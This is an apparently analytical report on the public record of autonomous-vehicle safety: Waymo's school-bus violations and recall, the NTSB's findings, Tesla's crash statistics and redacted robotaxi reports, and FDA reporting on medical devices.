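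These cameras are an unusually good source because they record every driver who passes, without any help from the manufacturer. They also allow a rough comparison with human drivers. The district records just over 7,000 illegal passes a year. By mid-January 2026, about halfway through the school year, Waymo's cars had made 24, or roughly 0.7% of the total to that point. They did better than the average driver if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin, and worse if they made up less.

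Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman's rough estimate was that they were perhaps ten times worse. For that estimate to hold, Waymo's share of encounters with stopped school buses would have to be below 0.1%, which is possible for a small fleet in a large city. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a part of the comparison that only Waymo can count.

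### A city without cameras

In Atlanta, reports depended on people who happened to see a violation. A local television investigation found at least six, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Education Week's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles district had no documented incidents and that other districts did not reply to Blad's questions.

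Waymo estimated in its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect, so cars with the same fault were also driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Miami. Some of those cities may have had fewer encounters with school buses, but Waymo's cars probably also broke this law in places where nobody was filming.

According to the recall report, Waymo detected the first known case of the fault through its own field monitoring, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Police issued no citation. This also happened on 22 September, but the report doesn't name a city, and its description doesn't quite match the Atlanta case, in which the car stopped. In October, Waymo's engineers identified the fault while analysing a rise in such events. It is unclear whether the company's monitoring or the citations from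 Austin prompted that analysis.

Waymo approved a software change on 30 October, three weeks before the district's letter, so it might have fixed the fault just as quickly without the Austin cameras. But the public might never have heard about the fault. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, cited the district's letter in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), and asked whether Waymo planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on one on 2 December. The recall report contains Waymo's fullest public explanation of the fault.

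### The cause in the recall report

Waymo had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The fix made waiting for the bus take precedence over clearing the way.

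This mechanism is specific and believable. Koopman had asked whether the behaviour had been there all along, and on Waymo's account it was new. He had pointed out that a new fault would weaken any safety claim based on accumulated mileage. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, all with earlier software. The recall report does not explain what changed in the prediction method or why testing missed the effect.

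The mechanism does not cover every violation either. Waymo tied only 12 citations to it, dated between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. At least seven of those must have had another cause or drawn no citation. Waymo also explained the Atlanta incident differently at the time, saying the car could not see the stop sign or the flashing lights, according to *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior*. This is plausible for a car approaching from the right, because the stop arm is on the left. If it is correct, the recall does not explain the event that started the federal investigation.

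### 12 January 2026

The NTSB opened its own investigation in January and issued a preliminary report on 3 March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It describes in detail one incident that happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. A westbound bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

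Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. In all, the Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus.

A bus camera would have recorded a Waymo that stopped and then set off too early, which is also what the recall fault looked like. The exchange with Novi distinguishes this case, and it can only have come from Waymo's records. An outsider with just the video would probably have concluded that the November fix had failed on that car.

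Waymo had not voluntarily disclosed the exchange. Senator Edward Markey had asked seven companies about any crash or near miss to which remote staff had contributed. In its reply to Markey (2026), dated two weeks before the NTSB's report, Waymo treated both its answer to that question and the frequency of requests for help as confidential.

### Human error in the headlines

The NTSB's report does not name a cause. It calls its information preliminary and says that "all aspects" of the incident remain under investigation while the agency determines the probable cause. Two days later, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the article itself correctly says that the agency has yet to determine the cause.

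*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026), a Reuters report, makes a smaller change to the NTSB's account by saying that the passing cars "prompted" the Waymo to send its question. The NTSB says only that three cars passed and that the Waymo then sent the question, and this sequence alone cannot establish that one caused the other. If Reuters is right, the software was treating other drivers' lawbreaking as evidence that the bus's signals were off, which would be a serious design problem.

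The worker's answer was wrong, and a correct one would probably have kept the car stopped, so human error is a fair description of part of what happened. The headline gave it as the cause before the NTSB had named one. But human error doesn't explain why the car needed help with a bus whose lights were flashing, or why one wrong answer was enough to let it proceed.

### Why the car asked, and why it obeyed

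The public record does not show what prompted the car's query. The software may have detected the bus but been uncertain about its lights. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo was working with the district on tests to understand stop-arm lighting patterns, which fits this explanation. The car was also heading east on a clear morning about half an hour after sunrise, so glare is possible. Or the passing cars may have caused the uncertainty, as Shepardson wrote. The software's second-by-second estimate of the signals' state would distinguish these explanations. If the estimate was uncertain before any car passed, the other drivers did not cause the uncertainty.

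Waymo's letter to Markey seems at first to contradict the NTSB on why a wrong answer let the car proceed. The company wrote that its cars can reject advice from remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the January incident casts doubt on this assurance.

Both may be right, because the assurance is narrower than it appears. Waymo says the car will refuse a suggested path that is unsafe in real-time conditions, but the worker in Novi gave the car information about the bus, not a path. If the lane ahead was clear, a check for obstacles would have given the car no reason to refuse, even though a child could have stepped out a moment later. To catch the mistake, the car would have needed to keep weighing its own view of the lights and stop arms against the worker's answer. The design documents and the log would show whether it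 did so and how much weight it gave the answer. Waymo could also rerun the recorded encounter with the answer changed to "Yes" or removed.

### How Waymo trains its remote staff

More is public about the remote staff, though mostly in general terms. Waymo states in its letter that about 70 are on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Staff must pass a test for each type of request before handling live requests, practise on recordings of real events, and recertify every six months. The company measures their correctness and handling time, and a worker who makes a mistake loses certification until they have retrained.

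In his report, Markey asks whether the worker had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The published facts make both explanations unlikely. The worker was in Michigan, whereas the staff who hold foreign licences are in the Philippines. Waymo gives a median delay of 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres, and the bus's signals stayed on long enough for several cars to pass.

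A poor image or a hurried answer seems more likely. Measuring how long workers take to answer could encourage haste, but nothing published shows that it did here. The image on the worker's screen, the time the worker took to answer and the error rate for this question would help identify the cause. NHTSA has asked Waymo for all video of remote staff's involvement in each incident and for the criteria that let a car proceed past a stopped bus.

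### Violations after the fix

The district wrote in its letter that five violations had occurred after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were not working. But Waymo installed the fix gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, so the five cars may not have had it yet. Waymo's assurance was at best premature, but these violations are weak evidence about whether the fix worked.

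Later cases are better evidence because, by Waymo's account, every affected car had the fix by then. The district reported another violation on 1 December, according to a Reuters story in the AI Incident Database. It then lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, and recorded two or three more violations afterwards. Others followed on 12 and 14 January and 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

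On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete, and the agency has not yet determined their causes.

The fix could have helped a good deal even if most of the violations came after it. School was in session for only about 13 weeks before the rollout ended and, if NHTSA's count ran to the following summer, for roughly 23 weeks afterward. Waymo's mileage had also doubled by February, to more than four million miles a week. If the rate per mile had stayed the same, we would expect more than three times as many violations after the fix as before. Even if the fix had halved the rate, most of the violations would still have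 come after it.

The totals would allow a proper comparison, but NHTSA marks them as confidential in its filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The filing also lists only eight citations from the Austin district, for unclear reasons.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools close for the summer and enforcement cameras don't record most of its cars' encounters with buses. The first known case of the fault covered by the recall also drew no citation.

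The NTSB was still investigating in November 2026. Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, so it may not appear until early 2028. Waymo has since issued other recalls, but those described by NHTSA (2026) concern flooded roads and closed freeway construction zones.

### Santa Monica: a collision the company reported

Eleven days after the East Oltorf Street incident, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required crash report five days later, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo describes its first call as voluntary, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The crash report was mandatory, so the collision would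 have entered federal records even without the call.

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from a school surveillance camera and from the Waymo itself. The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road from between that car and an SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. It braked and struck her near its front-right headlight. She had minor injuries.

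Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. In a blog post, it added that its peer-reviewed model predicted an impact speed of about 14 mph for a fully attentive human driver. Blad reports that Waymo called the difference a "significant reduction in impact speed and severity".

If the car braked steadily at 7 metres per second squared, it started braking about 3.6 metres before the point of impact. The table shows how other responses from that distance would have turned out.

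| Speed before braking | Start of braking, compared with the Waymo | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Same | 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.3 seconds later | 14 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.5 seconds later | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | Same | Stops just short |
| 15 mph | 0.3 seconds later | About 11 mph |
| 10 mph | 0.3 seconds later | Stops short |

Waymo's figure for a human driver therefore corresponds to braking about 0.3 seconds later than its car did, which is a modest and believable advantage for a machine. But if the human braked 0.2 seconds earlier, the result would be about 10 mph, and 0.2 seconds later would mean no braking at all, so the result depends largely on the reaction time the model assumes.

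Speed matters as much as reaction. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, the Waymo would have stopped just short of the girl. This holds for any steady braking rate, provided she ran out when the car was the same distance away. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. A model that starts its human driver at 17 mph can't be used to judge that. A careful parent might have been driving at 10 mph, although many people would have been driving at the 25 mph limit and would have hit her much harder.

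To check the comparison, outsiders would need the car's speed record and the recording that shows when the girl first became visible to the car's sensors and from a driver's seat. They would also need the model's starting speed, reaction time and braking rate, and how its results change when those inputs vary. The school's camera could provide an independent check on the car's speed. NHTSA has asked Waymo for synchronised video and for its analyses of the crash, but only the questions are legible in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

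Waymo chose to publish this result, and even if the model is sound, readers cannot tell how often it predicts that an attentive human would have avoided a collision that a Waymo car had. Waymo could answer this by running the model on every collision in its federal crash reports and publishing all the results.

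## Tesla crash data before and after confidential parts were released

Outsiders cannot check Waymo's comparison with a human driver because Waymo has not published the data behind it. Withheld parts of Tesla's crash data have twice become public, so we can see how such gaps affect outsiders' judgement. In the first case, a statistics company sued the government for the numbers behind a claim about Autopilot's safety. In the second, Tesla removed the redactions from its robotaxi crash reports after journalists had spent months interpreting the redacted versions.

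### The 40% claim

In January 2017 NHTSA closed its first investigation of Autopilot without finding a defect. It had opened the case after a Tesla drove under a trailer in Florida, killing the driver. In its closing report, NHTSA also wrote that Tesla's crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent" after the company installed Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function. The rate counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed. News outlets widely reported the finding as a vindication of Autopilot, and Tesla cited it in 2018 after the fatal Model X crash in Mountain View, according to Claims Journal.

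NHTSA did not publish the number of crashes or miles behind the two rates, so outsiders could not check how they were calculated. Its footnotes did reveal a weakness in the rates, which covered all driving before and after Autosteer was installed, whether or not it was on.

Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis firm in Maryland, describes how it got the crash data in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The company filed a freedom of information request in February 2017 and sued that June. NHTSA then refused the request, saying that disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court opinion went against the government, it released the spreadsheet in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

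### How missing miles produced a drop

NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla apparently supplied two odometer readings instead, the last one before installation and the next one after it. Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had two identical readings, which gave the exact mileage at installation.

| Cars | Mileage data around installation | Airbag crashes and miles before | Airbag crashes and miles after |
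|---|---|---|---|
| 5,714 | Exact mileage | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| 8,881 | Two readings with a gap between them | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| 14,260 | Only the later reading | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
| 14,791 | Neither reading | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |

Another 135 cars had other gaps in their data, but they hardly affect the result. NHTSA divided total crashes by total miles for each period. It counted 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer, or 1.33 per million, and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, or 0.81 per million. The second rate is 39% lower.

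But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes involved cars for which NHTSA had counted no earlier miles. NHTSA also left out the roughly 59 million miles that 8,881 cars drove during gaps between readings. Leaving out miles makes any crash rate too high, and the error is larger when the mileage total is small. Adding the 59 million miles would nearly double the earlier total but increase the later total by only a quarter.

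The next table shows how much the answer depends on these choices. Every row except the first leaves out the 18 crashes that had no corresponding mileage.

| Treatment of the 59 million missing miles | Crashes per million miles before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's calculation | 1.33 | 0.81 | −39% |
| Ignored | 1.05 | 0.81 | −22% |
| All driven after installation | 1.05 | 0.65 | −38% |
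| Split evenly | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0% |
| All driven before installation | 0.55 | 0.81 | +48% |

So the spreadsheet is compatible with a large fall, no change or a large rise in the crash rate. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the gaps were concentrated among cars with the fewest recorded miles before Autosteer, and took this as a sign that NHTSA had badly undercounted the earlier mileage.

The spreadsheet shows that about two thirds of the cars had accumulated miles before installation, and that NHTSA counted those miles for only half of these cars. A reader in 2017 could not have worked this out, because NHTSA had written that about a third of the cars had earlier miles.

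### Why the 59% rise does not show that Autosteer caused crashes

For the 5,714 cars with exact mileage, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. This is the only large group with no missing miles, but there are several reasons not to treat its result as the true answer.

This group includes only cars that survived until Autosteer became available. If a crash destroyed a car before then, both the car and the crash are missing, but a car destroyed afterwards still counts. Across the whole spreadsheet, 83 of the 86 cars that had an airbag crash before Autosteer went back on the road, which Quality Control Systems Corp. calls remarkable. That would be less surprising if most of the wrecked cars were missing from the data. Crashes that set off airbags often write off the car, and among the 5,714 cars, 19 missing crashes would be enough to make the crash rate before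 Autosteer equal the rate after it.

The counts are also small. If crashes occur at random, 32 before and 64 after are compatible with a true rise of between about 4% and 140%. These cars are only 13% of the total, and there is no explanation of why Tesla had exact mileage for them but not for the rest.

The company's statistical model gives another reason for doubt. In it, the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times higher with Autosteer installed, but cars were also less likely to crash the further they drove. The second result makes little sense unless crashed cars spent a long time off the road or the data are inaccurate. The company suggests both explanations and says it cannot judge how trustworthy the data are.

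The comparison would be weak even with perfect mileage data, because it includes crashes that happened with Autosteer off. Tesla had also switched on automatic emergency braking and other safety features before it released Autosteer, so some of the driving before Autosteer was done without them. NHTSA could have asked for data on the same models without Autopilot as a control group, but didn't. An insurance study that Quality Control Systems Corp. cites found 13% fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant effect on injury claims.

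In May 2018, before the reanalysis appeared, NHTSA called its own comparison "cursory" and said it had not assessed whether Autosteer was effective. In February 2019 it told reporters that it was reviewing the reanalysis "with interest". Tesla responded to the reanalysis by saying that the data covered only about 0.5% of the miles its cars had driven by then. The data were indeed old, but that objection applies equally to the 40% figure Tesla had been citing.

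Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who later criticised Cruise's redactions, told Claims Journal that this was not scandalous and that an overworked agency's rough calculation had taken on too much significance. He seems right about the calculation, but his account explains less well why the government then spent 17 months in court keeping the numbers from anyone who might check them.

To measure Autosteer's effect, an analyst would need to know the mileage at each crash and whether Autosteer was on, and would also need records of the cars that were scrapped early. Tesla may have had all of this.

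### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules for the crash reports that companies have had to file since 2021. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

| Deadline | Driver assistance systems | Automated driving systems |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | The same, or a vehicle towed away |
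| The 15th of the following month | Nothing further | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, or any damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

A company must report an allegation even if it has not verified it. It must file an update if it learns something important, but it does not have to look for more information. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours to prepare, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time.

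These rules took effect in June 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the amendment significantly eased the reporting duties but kept their basic structure, despite speculation about a repeal. The $1,000 threshold excludes many minor collisions in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi. A company's reported crash count could therefore have fallen in summer 2025 even if its driving hadn't changed.

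NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA tells companies to keep such claims narrow. Under the order, material covered by a proper claim, including a narrative, stays confidential until the agency's chief counsel rules on it.

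The data also depend on companies filing on time. In September 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a list of more than 120 reports that had arrived suspiciously late. Tesla had given the source of some reports as "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked what that meant and when the first employee had learned of each crash. It also asked about failures in the cars' communication hardware, and about crashes that owners had described in complaints or warranty claims but that Tesla might never have reported. If Tesla did not report such crashes, people studying its reports in those years had incomplete data and no way to tell.

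### Seventeen robotaxi crashes

Tesla started carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. For almost a year, it was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every crash narrative in full. It argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the information were published, because competitors could use it to judge Tesla's progress. In May 2026, Tesla withdrew its confidentiality claims, and all 17 narratives became public. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces them.

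They fall into five types:

- In eight crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla. It was stationary in six of them and creeping forward at 2 mph in another.
- In five, Tesla's software drove into something stationary: a chain across a car park entrance, a trailer hitch, a wooden pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck.
- In two, a remote operator was driving.
- In one, a dog ran into the road and hit the bumper. It was later seen running away.
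- In one, a tyre punctured on uneven pavement and then touched a kerb as the car pulled over.

Nobody was seriously hurt. The worst injury was to a safety monitor who reported pain after an SUV hit the car from behind. EVwire, in a summary favourable to Tesla, gives an average speed of 5.9 mph.

### What commentators had inferred

Before the release, readers could see only the unredacted fields, such as the month, the car's speed and the type of object or road user involved. In January 2026, Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* used these fields to describe nine crashes. A month later, *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) covered five more.

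| Description before the release | Tesla's narrative |
|---|---|
| Collision with a cyclist | A pedicab clipped the mirror of a Tesla waiting at a red light |
| Rear collision while backing, 6 mph | Another car reversed into the side of the Tesla |
| Collision with an SUV in a construction zone | An SUV crept into the back of a Tesla waiting at a red light |
| Hit a fixed object at 8 mph, causing a minor injury | A remote operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence |
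| Hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight | A punctured tyre touched a kerb as the car pulled over |
| Backed into fixed objects at 1 and 2 mph | The car backed into a pole and a kerb |

The commentators got the speeds and objects right because they copied them from the reports. They made mistakes about who had hit whom and who was driving. "We know a Tesla robotaxi hit a cyclist," Electrek wrote, but the report field showed only that the crash involved a cyclist. Gioino called the 17 mph crash "perhaps most damning", a reasonable guess from the fields that turned out to be wrong.

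Electrek had also written in January that Tesla was clearly not responsible for some of the crashes. After the release, it acknowledged that most were not the software's fault and said the secrecy had hurt Tesla. Futurism, writing when there were only three crashes, had taken the redactions as a sign that Tesla was obscuring something and asked, "what else is Tesla hiding?" Once released, two of those three narratives described SUVs running into the back of a Tesla.

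The redacted text included one embarrassing fact, that remote operators had driven two of the cars into obstacles, but far more of it would have helped Tesla. A reader who took redaction as evidence of guilt would have been wrong about most of these reports. However, the reports come from a single company, and Tesla chose when to release the redacted text.

The narratives are still Tesla's own account, and some conflict with other fields. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a later report from Austin. In its narrative, the Tesla stopped and an SUV then reversed into it, but the field for the Tesla's movement reads "Backing". Video would show which is correct. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a September 2026 report coded as a collision with a fixed object that sent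 a person to hospital. In the narrative, the car drove over a pothole at 29 mph and a passenger "alleged they sought medical care".

The narratives also don't explain why the software failed. In May 2026 a Tesla in Dallas hit a thin chain across a car park entrance, and a Tesla in Austin had done much the same eight months earlier. The cameras may have missed both chains, or the software may have detected them and treated them as harmless. Electrek suspects that radar or ultrasonic sensors would have helped. Tesla could test the first explanation by checking whether the chains appear in the software's list of detected objects.

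### Remote operators

In both of the 2025–26 crashes with a remote operator, the software had stopped making progress and the safety monitor had asked for help. The remote operator then took over and drove into a fence at 8 mph in one crash and a construction barricade at 9 mph in the other. A third crash followed in Houston in May 2026, when an operator trying to free a car from a dead-end road hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla entered "Remote" in the form's operator field for the first time in its report on the Houston crash. In its other reports, it had left the field blank or listed a person in the car, so even a careful reader of the unredacted fields would have thought the software was driving. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the number of crashes with a remote operator had reached five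 by November.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a crash report "ended in a collision". That is bound to be true, because an intervention that went well would not produce a crash report. Electrek also points out that Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over. The public record therefore doesn't show whether five crashes came from 50 interventions, which would be alarming, or from 50,000, which would not.

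### Crash counts without miles

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so journalists took Tesla's mileage from other sources, mainly a chart in its earnings report. Gioino divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla says an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis' crash rate four times as high. Gioino also used a government-based figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, which makes their rate more than eight times as high.

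The second comparison is unfair because it counts every reported robotaxi contact, while the other figure, according to Electrek, covers only crashes reported to the police. Few people would call the police over something as minor as a pedicab clipping their mirror. Tesla's figure for minor collisions is a better match, but it may still leave out contacts as slight as some of those in the robotaxi reports.

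Counting only the five crashes in which the software drove into something, or one every 160,000 miles, would unfairly favor Tesla, because the figures for human drivers include people who were hit by others. Neither count includes the crashes that safety monitors prevented.

Even the size of the fleet is uncertain. Electrek cites a tracking site that counted about 26 active Tesla robotaxis in three Texas cities in June 2026. In October, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which opened a review of a petition about the cars' speed, estimated the population at 1,000 cars. The fleet may have grown quickly, or the second figure may include cars that were rarely on the road. The two figures would produce very different crash rates per car.

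Crash counts are also hard to compare between companies, as NHTSA explains, because some cars send the manufacturer crash data almost immediately, while others send nothing and their manufacturer finds out only if the owner complains and mentions that driver assistance was on. A company with better data will report more crashes, even if its cars are no more dangerous. Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver assistance reports, according to Electrek, which accepts that Tesla's customers probably also drive the most miles with such systems. Medical device problems are under-reported too, but under-reporting varies so much between car companies that ranking them by crash count could be close to ranking them by how well their cars send data.

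Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Motorhead counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier, and argues that crashes have increased faster than miles driven. The newsletter notes that more of the driving is now in cities, where driving is harder for the software. Tesla may also have become better at finding and reporting crashes after NHTSA questioned it. Its answers to the agency's letter would show how many earlier crashes it had missed.

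NHTSA does not intend to fill these gaps. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published the same month as the robotaxi narratives, keeps the order unchanged. The agency described the reports as an early warning of defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparison. Citing the burden on companies, it declined to require them to report mileage or near misses, or to have their reports independently verified. It can still demand mileage in individual investigations. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment.

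That choice is defensible for a defect investigator, who needs to know which crashes to look into, but it is less helpful to anyone trying to decide whether the cars are safe.

### Matching redacted reports to known deaths

Tesla released its robotaxi crash narratives but still redacts almost all of those for its driver assistance systems. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Electrek has been trying to identify the fatal crashes behind Tesla's reports. It converts the time in a report to local time, then looks for a news story with the same city, month, type of car and outcome. It accepts a match only if no other crash that month fits. By mid-October 2026 it had identified nine crashes, including the one that killed the motorcyclist in Moraine, Ohio. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on further cases in November.

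The matches look reliable. In one case, Electrek had noticed that a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, was missing from the federal data, and it appeared in the next release. The matches establish that a driver assistance system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash, an important fact that the original news stories had left out.

A report that driver assistance was engaged doesn't establish what the system did. In Clute, Texas, a Model 3 left the road at 104 mph and its driver died. Police suspected a medical emergency, and Electrek found that Tesla had reported driver assistance as engaged. A redacted report of the Katy crash would have looked much the same, with the system engaged and a very high speed, and would not have shown that the driver had floored the accelerator. The pedal data from Clute would show whether the driver there did too.

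In two other matches, in Lake Mary, Florida, and Mesa, Arizona, a 2020 Model 3 was standing still in a live motorway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind, killing the driver. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or stopped because the driver had not responded to its warnings, or the driver may have stopped the car. These explanations have very different implications for Tesla, and the logs should show which one is correct in each case.

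Electrek sometimes infers more than the data allow. It argues that a crash at a stop sign in New Jersey points to Full Self-Driving rather than the simpler Autopilot, even though the car at Key Largo ran a stop sign with Autopilot on. The software version would show which system was in use, but Tesla redacts it. Electrek has filed public records requests with local police, partly to find out whether they received Tesla's raw data or only its interpretation.

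The project also cannot show how common such crashes are. It finds only those that made the local news and happened in places with few other fatal crashes, so it misses an unknown number in large cities.

### Tesla's safety statistics and the senators' letter

Tesla does publish rates of its own. In 2025, according to Gioino, it reported one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, against one every 963,000 miles for Teslas without it. It has also claimed that Full Self-Driving is far safer than a human driver. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine such claims, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that drew on a Reuters investigation. They made four main criticisms:

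- Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash against Full Self-Driving only if the software was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30.
- Its data came from the cars' own transmissions, which a severe crash can cut off.

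All four would make Tesla's software look safer than it is. The first is the most serious because it is easy to avoid. The senators say federal figures for airbag crashes were available. The third is more debatable. A driver may take over eight seconds before a crash because the software has done something dangerous, and under Tesla's rule the crash would count as the human's. But a driver who has been in control for 25 seconds may have caused a crash alone, and it would still be included under NHTSA's rule. NHTSA chose its window to decide which crashes companies should report, not which ones the software caused.

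The fourth criticism is true in principle, since NHTSA had found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's remote reporting missed. Its importance depends on how many severe crashes go unrecorded, and the letter has no figure for that. The car in the Key Largo crash did send its data after hitting a parked vehicle at about 62 mph.

In their letter, the senators overstate the redactions when they ask why NHTSA lets Tesla hide "all details" of its crashes. Companies can withhold only three fields under the order. If every detail had been hidden, Electrek could not have matched any reports. But the senators' main complaint about redaction still applies to driver-assistance crashes, where the narrative is usually the only field that could explain what happened.

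In Tesla's defence, the company acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damaged hardware can prevent it from recording a crash. Tesla also largely answers the objection about older vehicles by including a comparison with its own cars driven without Autopilot. That comparison doesn't account for road type, however, and people use driver assistance more on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Tesla could also fairly complain that its detailed crash data make it look worse than rivals who hear about fewer of their crashes.

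The senators did not recalculate Tesla's figures, so their letter does not show whether the advantage would disappear or only shrink. Tesla could answer much of this question by publishing its crashes and miles for each type of road, with the software on and off, and repeating the calculation with a 30-second window. An outside auditor could then compare the crash list with police and insurance records to see how many severe crashes were missing from the list.

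## Reports to the US medical device regulator about devices that use AI

Medical device makers had to report harm to a US regulator decades before carmakers had to report crashes involving driving software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes these reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. It receives several hundred thousand each year, according to its *Device Adverse Event Overview*. Researchers have few other public records of how medical AI goes wrong in practice.

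### Who reports, and what a report contains

A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. It has 30 days to report, or five working days for some high-risk events. Importers and "user facilities", such as hospitals and nursing homes, also have reporting duties. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. More than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, so the public mostly reads the manufacturer's account of a failure.

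A report describes the event and classes it as a death, an injury or a malfunction. It has codes for problems with the device and the patient, and a narrative in which the manufacturer can add its own evaluation. The FDA replaces trade secrets with "(b)(4)", which refers to an exemption in freedom of information law. The form suits hardware better than software. It has fields for the lot number, the expiry date and the day the device went back to the manufacturer, but the FDA's list of published fields includes none for the software version or for whether the device uses AI.

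Under federal rules, a company that files a report may deny that its device caused or contributed to the event. This probably encourages reporting, since companies would be more reluctant to file if doing so meant admitting fault. But it also means that a report may contain no claim about what caused the event.

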